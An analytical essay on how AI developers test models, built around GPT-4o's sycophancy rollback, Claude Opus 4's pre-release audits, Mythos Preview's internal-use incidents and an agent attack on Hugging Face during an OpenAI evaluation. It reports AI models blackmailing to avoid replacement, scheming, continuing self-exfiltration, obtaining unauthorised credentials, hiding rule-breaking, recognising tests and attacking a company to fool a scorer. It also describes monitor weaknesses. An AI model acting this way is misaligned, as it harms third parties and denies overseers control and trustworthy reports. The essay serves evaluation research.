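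Still, someone has to decide how much sycophancy is too much. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, agrees that the company should have tested for sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he also asks what the tests would have shown. If OpenAI had compared the new version only with the March version, which was already sycophantic, the increase could have understated the problem.

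A single score can also mislead in the other direction, because a model can become less sycophantic by refusing to change its mind, even when a user points out a real mistake. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how far models defer to users with how far they revise an answer when given good reason to. The two tend to rise and fall together in both leading commercial and open-weight models. The paper therefore recommends testing both, so that a developer doesn't mistake stubbornness for an improvement.

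### The case for learning from real use

OpenAI also concludes that its tests will never catch everything and that some problems will show up only when people use a model. It had not foreseen how many people would turn to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it says it saw much less of a year earlier. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) makes the general argument for the company that some faults appear only across the full range of real use, however much a developer tests in the laboratory.

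The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) independently supports this. It applies the evaluation gap to risk as well as usefulness, and concludes that results before deployment do not reliably predict either. It also notes that standard tests miss risks that arise when people use AI in new areas and for new tasks, and ChatGPT's new role as a confidant fits that description. The gap in this case did not depend on evaluation awareness, because no automated test measured the behaviour.

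The April episode partly supports OpenAI's argument, since users found within two days what its tests had missed. But the flattery they found was the silly kind, which was easy to notice and fun to share. A person whose delusion the model has just confirmed is much less likely to complain, and may give the answer a thumbs-up.

Evidence from real use was available for weeks before the update, but OpenAI was not collecting most of it. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. OpenAI was then monitoring conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but had not yet begun to search them for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

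Users had also not agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI admits that it did not announce the update properly, because it expected the change to be subtle, although Altman did mention it on X. The Tech Justice Law Project sues on behalf of people who say ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives. In one case, it alleges that OpenAI's business strategy was to release powerful products and learn from what happened. A company can get some of the same information from a smaller group who know they are testing the product, and it is hard to see why it should need hundreds of millions of people for the first trial of a change in a model's personality.

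### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making things up) as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. In July 2025, Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

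OpenAI also proposed an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try a model before release and give direct feedback. This is close to Royce's advice to involve the customer before delivery. Volunteers could explain what bothered them about a model, whereas ratings in the A/B test recorded only whether users liked an answer. But people who volunteer to test software are probably not the ones most at risk from it, and the demand for GPT-4o's return suggests that some of them would have praised the fault.

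OpenAI's more recent *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test a new model on real conversations before its release. The method takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Other models then search the replacements for bad behaviour. The new model is also less likely to recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified about 5 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, the same as for real ones, compared with nearly 100 percent for traditional tests.

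In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which a bad behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they think engineers can reduce.

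This method could probably have caught the flattery of April 2025, which was common and easy to see in a single reply, if OpenAI had told the models doing the search to count flattery as a fault. It would be less useful for the slower problem in OpenAI's first statement, which said the company had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The simulation replaces one reply and stops there, so it can't show how a person responds to weeks of agreement.

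## Claude Opus 4, May 2025: testing throughout fine-tuning

In May 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which it had tested repeatedly during fine-tuning. Some early snapshots would help plan a terrorist attack if instructed to, and Anthropic largely corrected this before release. It had less success with two other faults that it also found before release. The case also raises a difficulty that Royce did not have to consider, because the programs he wrote about did not learn from tests. AI developers often use test results to train a model further, and the model may then learn to pass the test while keeping the fault.

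### How Anthropic tested the snapshots

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published with the model, reports the results. To measure dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic tested several snapshots as well as the final candidates for release. It removed the safety training from some of them so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Different snapshots did best in different subjects, and to be cautious, Anthropic gave its decision-makers the scores of all of them.

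Anthropic also carried out its first broad assessment of how a model tends to behave, looking for hidden goals, deception, flattery and attempts to undermine safeguards. The largest source of evidence was an automated audit, in which one AI model tests another. A researcher gives the auditing model an instruction, such as to persuade the model under test to betray its users. The auditor writes a system prompt, invents tools and their output, and holds a conversation that usually has 16 messages and 16 replies. If one approach fails, it can rewind the conversation and try another. A third model then scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception or manipulation. Anthropic compiled 207 of these instructions and could repeat the audit during training because it runs mostly by itself.

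### Snapshots that obeyed harmful instructions

The most worrying fault was that early snapshots often obeyed system prompts that asked for something harmful. In one simulation, the system prompt described the model as a dark-web shopping assistant, and a snapshot looked for weapons-grade nuclear material and recommended a seller. Other snapshots gave advice on attacking major infrastructure. In a narrower test, Anthropic set the model up to deceive an app's users, for example by selling them sham medical products, and early snapshots complied almost every time.

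While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It put the dataset back, but doubts that the omission was the only cause. It had to change its fine-tuning in several ways, over several rounds, before the model was about as cautious as earlier Claude models.

This is close to the best case for testing early. The fault came at least partly from fine-tuning, Anthropic found it during fine-tuning and corrected it with more fine-tuning, and nobody was hurt because the drug deals and attacks were simulated. A test just before release would probably have found such a blatant fault too, but Anthropic would then have had to start several rounds of correction on a model it thought was finished, perhaps with a release date already set. Since the correction needed only fine-tuning, early testing probably saved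 more time than computing power. It may also have spared Anthropic the temptation to release the model after the first round of correction.

### Apollo's advice against deployment

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, to examine an early snapshot. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal by covert means such as lying to the people in charge of it. The snapshot schemed more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before. It forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future versions of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot "either internally or externally". (Anthropic introduced a separate test before internal use only later, with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.)

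Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour itself. It mainly blamed the fault with system prompts, which it had not yet corrected in that snapshot, because in most of the tests Apollo had told the model to pursue some goal whatever the consequences. Anthropic trained the model further but released it without new results from Apollo's tests. Based on its own audit, which included similar scenarios, it judged that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models.

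Apollo Research later ran its tests on the released model and published the results in June 2025 in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. According to the paper, the rate of scheming had roughly halved when the prompt gave the model a goal without emphasizing it, or gave no goal, but it was still higher than for any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When the prompt added that nothing else mattered, the rate had not changed significantly.

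These results count somewhat against Anthropic's explanation. If the snapshot schemed mainly because it obeyed system prompts too readily, the correction should have helped most where the prompt was most forceful, but it helped least there. Anthropic could have learned this before release with little work by rerunning the tests Apollo had already built.

Apollo Research has since called its advice a "soft recommendation" and is unsure whether it was too cautious. Apollo did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or what safeguards it would have, and found it hard to predict real behaviour from such simple scenarios. It would now recommend finding out where the scheming came from and doing more safety training before deployment. This seems a better use of an early result, because developers can learn from testing a snapshot what to correct, but not whether a model that doesn't yet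 exist will be safe to release.

### Two faults that remained at release

Another fault involved self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to computers outside the company's control. Opus 4 rarely tried this, but if it was told in its instructions that it had already escaped and should carry on, it generally did. Anthropic found that its ordinary training had barely penalised this behaviour, and added training to correct it only "very late in training". The behaviour was still largely present in the released model.

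Anthropic thinks this fault is related to the one with system prompts. The model was too deferential in both cases, and here it was deferring to what it took to be an earlier copy of itself. Anthropic largely corrected the system-prompt fault, which it worked on over several rounds, but largely failed to correct this one, which it addressed near the end. That fits Royce's warning, but the evidence is only suggestive. The tendency to continue an escape may be harder to train away. Anthropic may also have felt less urgency about it, since it believed its security would stop a model of this ability from escaping.

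The best-known finding is that Opus 4 used blackmail. Anthropic asked it to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for this was having an affair. In its system prompt, Anthropic also asked the model to think about how whatever it did would affect its goals in the long run. Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs even when the emails stated that its replacement was more capable and shared its values. It did so more often when they implied that the replacement did not share its values.

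Anthropic deliberately left Opus 4 only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the model would blackmail anyone in an office. Given other options, it strongly preferred to plead its case, for example by emailing the people making the decision. The comparison with earlier models is more informative, because they also resorted to blackmail in this kind of scenario, but less often.

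Anthropic found this fault before release but did not yet know its cause. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's later explanation. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats with a user, whereas in the blackmail scenario the model acts on its own with tools such as email. In unfamiliar situations like this, the model seems to fall back on what it learned in pre-training about how AI characters behave, much of it probably from science fiction. As evidence, the researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related scenario when they gave the AI a name other than Claude.

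Royce assumed that a team that found a fault early enough would know how to redesign the system. Here Anthropic had to do months of research first, and its customers used Opus 4 in the meantime. More frequent testing would not have helped much unless it had also revealed the cause.

### When a test guides training

The main objection to continuous evaluation is that a test stops being independent evidence once a developer has used it to guide training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 20 percent of situations of a certain kind, and that a test covers one in twenty of those situations. The developer trains the model on cases like the ones in the test. Misbehaviour falls to 1 percent in the situations the test covers and stays at 20 percent in the rest. The test now shows a rate of 1 percent, while the true rate is about 19 percent. The test has not changed, but the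 chance that it finds the fault, which is d in the break-even rule, has fallen sharply.

Anthropic came close to this with Opus 4. During reinforcement learning, it used a few dozen prompts made with the same tool that ran its automated audit. In an appendix to its pilot report on the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage its developer's work, Anthropic (2025) calls this unusual enough to mention, but is confident the audit remained valid. It argues that a few dozen prompts were too few to teach the model about the tests, and that the model's behaviour did not noticeably change even on the narrow subjects the prompts covered. The auditor also generates new scenarios each time it runs, and Anthropic added dozens of new tests after making the prompts.

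The points about new scenarios and new tests are more convincing. If the prompts had no visible effect, they did not contaminate the audit, but they also did not reduce the behaviour that Anthropic had seen in early snapshots and wanted to reduce.

Anthropic also used test results to decide how much safety training to do and how far to emphasise system prompts. A developer who adjusts training in response to a score will tend to choose changes that improve it, even if the training data contains no test questions. This influence is weaker than that of training on the questions, and it is hard to avoid, since there is little point in testing early if the results cannot affect training.

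Training data can also spoil a test by accident. Anthropic had published about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment in which it falsely told an earlier model that its training served the interests of a poultry company called Jones Foods. The transcripts ended up in Opus 4's pre-training data without the instructions that explained the fiction, and an early snapshot sometimes behaved as if Jones Foods had helped train it. Instead of removing the transcripts and repeating pre-training, which would have been the most expensive kind of correction, Anthropic fine-tuned the model on better answers to the same prompts. This largely worked, but Anthropic could no longer trust any test based on that experiment. It now marks such transcripts so that developers can filter them out. Anthropic was also unsure whether it had kept one of its sycophancy tests out of the training data.

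METR reviewed the sabotage report from outside Anthropic, with access to unpublished material. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 was low. However, METR thinks Anthropic may have been overconfident about how the model tends to behave, because Opus 4 could follow a simple bad tendency without revealing it in its reasoning. METR judged the risk low partly because the model's abilities were limited, and that reason will weaken as models improve.

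### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect of training a model on cases much like the ones used to test it. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often, on average, it misbehaved in three scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained copies of the model on examples of the AI behaving well.

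| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More scenarios with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

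Training on similar scenarios could bring the score close to zero, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on automated audits that the researchers had held back from this training. Kutasov and colleagues therefore call the approach risky, because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much less common overall. They think the approach is still sensible for a narrow problem, such as one trick for getting round a model's refusals, where the test covers nearly everything that matters.

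In the examples used for the training on advice, a user has the dilemma and the AI helps them think it through, so they look much less like the test. This training needed about a twenty-eighth as much text to reach the same score, and the resulting model also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is wrong carries over to new situations better than only showing it good actions.

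Anthropic also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In separate runs on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's experiment with documents about well-behaved AI found no significant benefit on realistic agentic tasks. The two companies used different models and documents, so which result is more typical is unclear.

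This research affects how to interpret later models' scores. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's tests for blackmail and similar behaviour. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on cases like the test. Sonnet 4.5 also reached a blackmail rate near zero, yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training. Anthropic itself did not trust Haiku 4.5's results, and withheld the full figures because the model so often remarked that it was in a test, according to a passage from its system card quoted by Willison.

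The evidence for Claude Opus 4.5, released soon afterwards, is better because it also scored zero, but without being trained on these cases. In about 1,800 audit conversations, its overall misbehaviour score was more than 60 percent lower than Opus 4.1's, and Anthropic found no clear, serious case in which it obeyed a harmful system prompt.

### Keeping some tests back

The usual reply to the objection is to keep some tests out of training and use them only as a check. Machine-learning researchers have long done this by dividing their data into three parts: one to train a model, one to compare versions of it, and one to measure the final version once. Kutasov and colleagues follow a similar principle. They look for the cause of a fault, try corrections, and prefer those that also improve the model's results on a test unlike anything in the training data.

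However, a test kept out of the training data can still influence the developer's decisions. Kutasov and colleagues compared many training methods by their scores on the blackmail scenario and similar ones, so the scores helped to choose the method even where the training data contained nothing like those scenarios. That is why the separate audits matter. For the strictest check, the people training the model should not see the results until they have finished.

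Apollo's tests would have suited this purpose well, because Anthropic did not have their full details and so could hardly have trained on them directly. But Apollo ran them in the middle of training, when Anthropic's own tests were already finding the same faults, rather than at the end, when an independent result would have been more useful.

A test held back until the end finds faults late, which is the disadvantage Royce described. It also loses some of its independence once a developer uses the result to correct the model, so the developer needs another test to check the correction. It is probably best to run most tests early and often, so that the final check rarely finds anything serious, and to keep writing new ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) shows why new tests are useful. Anthropic had by then made substantial progress on the original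 blackmail tests, but new scenarios revealed other failures in models from several companies, including secretly changing code and helping to conceal fraud. Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for such cases, so their results do not show how common these failures are in real use.

Holding a test back does less to prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise an unfamiliar test by how artificial it looks. The problem seemed small with Opus 4. Anthropic saw clear signs of awareness in about 5 percent of audit conversations, and the model's behaviour changed little when they appeared. Training can make the problem worse. Parts of Anthropic's training process accidentally encouraged some later models to reason about whether they were being tested, and Anthropic removed those parts before it finished Opus 4.5. Even so, in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned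 the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that it seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally. The effect on its behaviour was still modest.

Anthropic also kept testing Opus 4 after release, and learned how serious another fault was. Before release, it had tested the model with simulated users who had delusions, and found the results mostly encouraging because the model gently disagreed with them early in a conversation. A larger investigation after release showed that in long conversations, Opus 4 often gave in and began to affirm the delusion if the user kept insisting. Too few of the earlier test conversations had been long enough to reveal this. Anthropic changed the system prompt to reduce the behavior, and changed the training of newer models.

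## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: testing before internal use

When Anthropic developed Claude Opus 4, it had no separate test before internal use. It introduced one in February 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. The test lasted a day, and Anthropic then let its staff use the model. The most worrying behaviour appeared only while staff were using it for their work.

### How a model can do harm before release

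Manufacturers test cars, toys and medicines shortly before selling them. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR pointed out that this makes sense when the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can also endanger the public while it is still inside the company, and METR described three ways this could happen.

The first risk is theft. Once a company has trained a model, someone can steal the weights even if nobody is using them, and testing does little to prevent that. Withdrawing the model from customers stops them misusing it, and stopping internal use ends the risk from staff use, but neither step rules out theft. The second risk is misuse by employees, who could secretly use a very capable model for their own purposes. The third is misbehaviour by the model during training or internal use, which might include persuading or coercing people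 into helping it.

METR recommended that companies forecast a model's abilities before training it, and test for dangerous ones at least before widespread internal use. It also recommended better security against theft, and better monitoring for misuse by staff or misbehaviour by the model. It conceded that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime, and is probably necessary, but thought companies were neglecting the other measures.

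METR's argument was mostly about what future models might do, and it gave no example of a model that had caused such harm. But companies now have models that they don't intend to release, and a test required only before release would never apply to them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2 appears to be more powerful than the company's best Mythos model. thezvi's commentary in *Anthropic Risk Report* adds that Anthropic will use Model 2 only internally.

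### A day of tests

Mythos Preview was a large advance on Anthropic's earlier models, especially in cybersecurity. It could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Largely for this reason, Anthropic gave it only to a limited number of partners to use in defending software.

Anthropic describes the new test in the model's system card, published in April 2026. Before the test was introduced, staff could use a snapshot of a model as soon as its results during training were good enough, and could connect it to agentic tools such as Claude Code, in which a model writes and runs programs with little supervision. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's systems.

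For 24 hours, Anthropic therefore kept the first usable version out of these tools and gave access only to a small group of testers. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time, including these:

| Assessment | What the testers wanted to know |
|---|---|
| A larger automated audit | Does the model misbehave in invented situations? |
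| The same kind of audit, with evaluation awareness suppressed | Does it behave worse when it is less able to recognise a test? |
| Tests of skill at evading safeguards | Could it get past monitoring if it tried? |
| Checks for sandbagging | Does it do badly on purpose when tested for dangerous abilities? |
| Reasoning without written steps | How much can it work out without leaving a record? |
| Replay of a week of real prompts | How does it respond to requests from Anthropic's own coding work? |
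| Review of recent training | What has it been doing during reinforcement learning? |
| Attempts by security specialists | Will it steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys? |

The testers found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure. They also saw some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have done work it had not done. The team recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and internal use began on February 24.

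IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this review an important detail that others overlooked. The review is close to the minimum METR had asked for a year earlier.

### What staff found when they used the model

Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of the model. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped every similar evaluation that colleagues were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another employee asked for help preparing some code, and the model posted it on a public website, which the employee had not wanted. In several cases the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately not given it. In rare cases it broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

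Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was using unacceptable means to finish the tasks people had given it, and that it had no hidden goal. The company admits that it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first let staff use them.

The known harm fell mainly on Anthropic and its employees. Some outside partners also had early versions but reported no serious incidents of this kind. Anthropic changed the training several times in response. It has not seen the final version behave as badly, though that version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. Anthropic found the fault before it released the model to its partners in April, which was early for a check before release but late by METR's standard, because the model already had access to the company's systems.

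During training, Anthropic had already seen the model exploit loopholes to complete tasks, but could not tell whether it would do anything similar in real work. Over much of the training run, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent, usually to download something that made the task easier. As with GPT-4o, people had seen part of the problem early but did not know how serious it was.

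Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another sign that was easier to act on. In February, the model began to leave notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a snapshot from before the model had learned these habits, changed the training tasks and resumed. The correction set training back by three days, which is a good example of how frequent checks can limit lost work.

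Correcting the source of such habits took longer. By spring, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them, and in April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks and fixed those tasks before using them again. This work was much closer to Royce's redesign than going back three days was. More automated checks would not have been enough, because people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

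### Why the test missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic gives three reasons. First, its automated auditor has trouble generating convincing sessions that are very long, which were the ones Anthropic worried about most. The worst behaviour is also rare, so testers would have needed many such sessions. Second, limiting access to a few people made the test safer, but the model was used for fewer kinds of work than it would be in general use. Third, the testers had only 24 hours, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

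Anthropic still thinks the test was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models. Next time, it wants to practise the tests on an even earlier snapshot, so that technical problems do not use up the limited time. It is also developing more tests that run inside the tools its staff use.

Anthropic's dry run on an earlier snapshot resembles Royce's pilot version, since both are early trials meant to find problems before the main one. But Royce wanted the pilot to reveal faults in the product, while the dry run is mainly meant to reveal faults in the test. A snapshot that is not yet good at long tasks may also not show the recklessness that appears when staff trust a more capable one with more responsibility.

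A gradual start to internal use would be closer to what Royce had in mind. A company could begin with a few teams doing varied but easily reversible work, monitor everything the model does, and give it more users and permissions only if the results are good. That would also ease the conflict between limiting access and testing the model on many kinds of work. But it would slow the company's research, and a company that expects a new model to speed up that research will be tempted to shorten the process.

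### How many samples it takes to see a rare fault

The monitoring results in the system card make it possible to estimate how much testing it takes to find a rare fault. Anthropic found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002 percent. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long task contains many of them.

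Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of completions, and testers examine n of them. The chance that none of them shows the behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the testers need this to be 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. At a rate of 0.01 percent, testers need about 30,000 completions. At 0.0002 percent, they need about 1.5 million. Both numbers of completions are minimums, because Anthropic says only that the rates are below these percentages. If the true rate is half as high, testers need twice as many completions.

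By the same formula, a clean test result doesn't rule out many cases in real use. If testers examine 30,000 completions and find no cases, the rate could still be as high as 0.01 percent, or 1,000 cases in 10 million completions.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, that the behaviour is as common in the test as in real use, and that the testers recognise it whenever it occurs. None of these assumptions is quite true. Completions from the same task resemble each other, so 30,000 completions from a few hundred long tasks provide less information than they would if each came from a different task.

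Monitors also recognise bad behaviour imperfectly. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card, reports that one of its automated monitors flagged 72 percent of a set of artificial examples of bad reasoning. If a monitor catches 72 percent of real cases, the numbers rise to about 42,000 and 2.1 million. The monitor also flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary internal traffic. At that rate it would flag 18,000 of 1.5 million completions, and perhaps three of those would show the behaviour the testers are looking for. Anthropic filters the flags automatically, and its researchers then read about 50 cases a week.

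The assumption about real use probably matters most here. If an audit conversation has 16 replies, as Opus 4's usually did, 30,000 completions is fewer than 2,000 conversations. Anthropic produced at least tens of thousands of test transcripts over its whole assessment of Mythos Preview, so a day of automated testing could plausibly have produced 2,000. But Anthropic found that the model most often tried to get round restrictions when it lacked the access it needed for a task or when a fault in its tools obstructed it, and a test in which everything works will seldom produce either situation.

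Testers can therefore do better by choosing situations carefully than by running more of the same ones. If a behaviour occurs in 1 percent of completions when the tools are broken, about 300 independent samples with broken tools give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. But testers have to know which situations to create, and Anthropic learned that partly from the incidents.

### When a model suspects that it is being tested

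Even a very large number of tests may not be enough if the model can recognise them. Anthropic had previously looked for evaluation awareness mainly in what its models wrote. For Mythos Preview, it also examined the model's internal activity. In about 29 percent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found evidence that the model had privately considered whether it was being tested.

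This does not mean that the model was sure it was being tested, or behaved differently, in 29 percent of cases. Anthropic had not used the method on earlier models, so the figure can't be compared with the 5 percent for Opus 4, which counted only visible signs. Anthropic thinks the rate is low enough that, together with its other evidence, it can understand the model's behaviour reasonably well.

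Whether that is right depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it breaks a rule 1 percent of the time when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a random 29 percent of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.71 percent, close to the true 1 percent. But if it suspects exactly the tests that offer a tempting chance to break the rule, which may well be the ones that look most artificial, the measured rate will be zero.

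More tests reduce the error from chance, but not the error from differences between the test and real use. In the formula above, p is zero in the test, so no number of samples is large enough.

Anthropic tried to measure the problem by weakening the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, then running the tests again. The model became modestly more likely to follow harmful system prompts and to help people misuse it. Its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little, which is some reassurance, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would expose a model that behaved badly only in situations it classified as real.

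thezvi doubts Anthropic's later claim that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. If a model is dangerous, he argues, awareness undermines them far more than it otherwise would. This seems right, because a well-behaved model has nothing to hide when it notices a test. The average effect across models that are mostly safe says little about how far tests would be wrong about the one that is not.

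### Monitoring real work inside the company

Anthropic deals with this problem mainly by relying on records of real internal use. These records show what the model does in real work, whether or not it treats that work as a test. The company also used them to find the behaviour that its 24-hour test had missed.

The monitoring happens mostly after the model has acted. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6 at the time, reads the new model's output and, for some of the work, the staff's requests as well. It flags suspicious cases, which researchers then examine. The monitoring covers most, but not all, of the agentic work at Anthropic. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system.

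The main disadvantage is that ordinary work is less varied and less hostile than a good test. Anthropic's staff rarely try to trick the model into doing something terrible, but outsiders will. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to introduce faults into code. The model did this only after someone had used it in several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic's auditors did not detect the behaviour, although they had succeeded in three earlier exercises of this kind. The company's monitoring detects the behaviour when it occurs, but nothing in its current work would trigger it. The behaviour could appear later if staff began to use a new tool.

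A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real events as a test. In a later incident, Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions on the real internet while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the model's surroundings contained clear evidence that it was not in a simulation, and that it still took such actions when researchers made this evidence more obvious. Its stated belief therefore probably doesn't fully explain its actions.

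Looking for faults through internal use is also reasonable only if the company can undo what the model does. Anthropic could restart the evaluations that the model had stopped, but it could not have recalled stolen weights, and it may not be able to remove every copy of something posted in public. Monitoring after the fact does not prevent such harm, so the company also needs limits on what the model can reach and systems that block dangerous actions as they happen.

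Anthropic's monitoring also had gaps. In August 2026, the company admitted that it had concentrated on internal coding agents and paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. For most of these, it had only checked a sample of the records afterwards. After incidents that summer, it built a system to stop a model that tries to escape from a test environment, and extended its monitoring to most other agentic use within the company.

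### What Anthropic reported about later models

Anthropic gave the 24-hour test its own section in the system card for Mythos Preview. The cards for Claude Mythos 5 in June and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September have no such section. Anthropic may well have repeated the test, as it said it would, but outsiders cannot easily compare the results or see whether the practice runs helped.

The later cards do report what monitoring found. Anthropic used early snapshots of Mythos 5 extensively before releasing it, and found that the model got round restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview, again in less than 0.01 percent of completions. Monitoring also revealed behaviour that would have been hard to plan a test for. Several copies of the model, accidentally given the same workspace, began shutting down one another's programs and trying to protect their own.

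Measuring evaluation awareness had not become much easier. Anthropic found that its methods gave inconsistent results for Mythos 5, partly because a model can be aware of a test in several ways. A model may mention a test without being asked, identify one when asked, or show signs of suspicion only in its internal activity.

With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found rare cases of the model bypassing safeguards during internal use, sometimes by overstating what a user had allowed. During training, Anthropic also found that some tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that the model had started doing this in other tasks too. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from future training runs.

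Anthropic acknowledged in the same card that its automated audit still covered very long tasks relatively thinly, which was one of the main gaps in the test of Mythos Preview. It also noted that outside evaluators had caught several recent incidents that its own evaluations had missed.

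## The Hugging Face attack, July 2026: harm during an evaluation

The incidents with Mythos Preview mostly harmed Anthropic itself. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. On July 8, some began leaving messages for each other in a shared internal service. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000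 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI describes the damage in a technical report published on August 26, the same day as METR's. Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used several people's accounts on other services. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models.

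### Why the agents attacked

To pass a task, an agent had to submit a piece of data called a flag as proof that its attack had worked. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

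OpenAI (2026) first wrote, on July 21, that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions, and its technical report still describes the motive in much the same way. If the agents were only trying to get the answers, keeping the answers out of reach would solve part of the problem. But if METR is right, agents may target the scoring system wherever it is, and OpenAI has to change what they learn in training.

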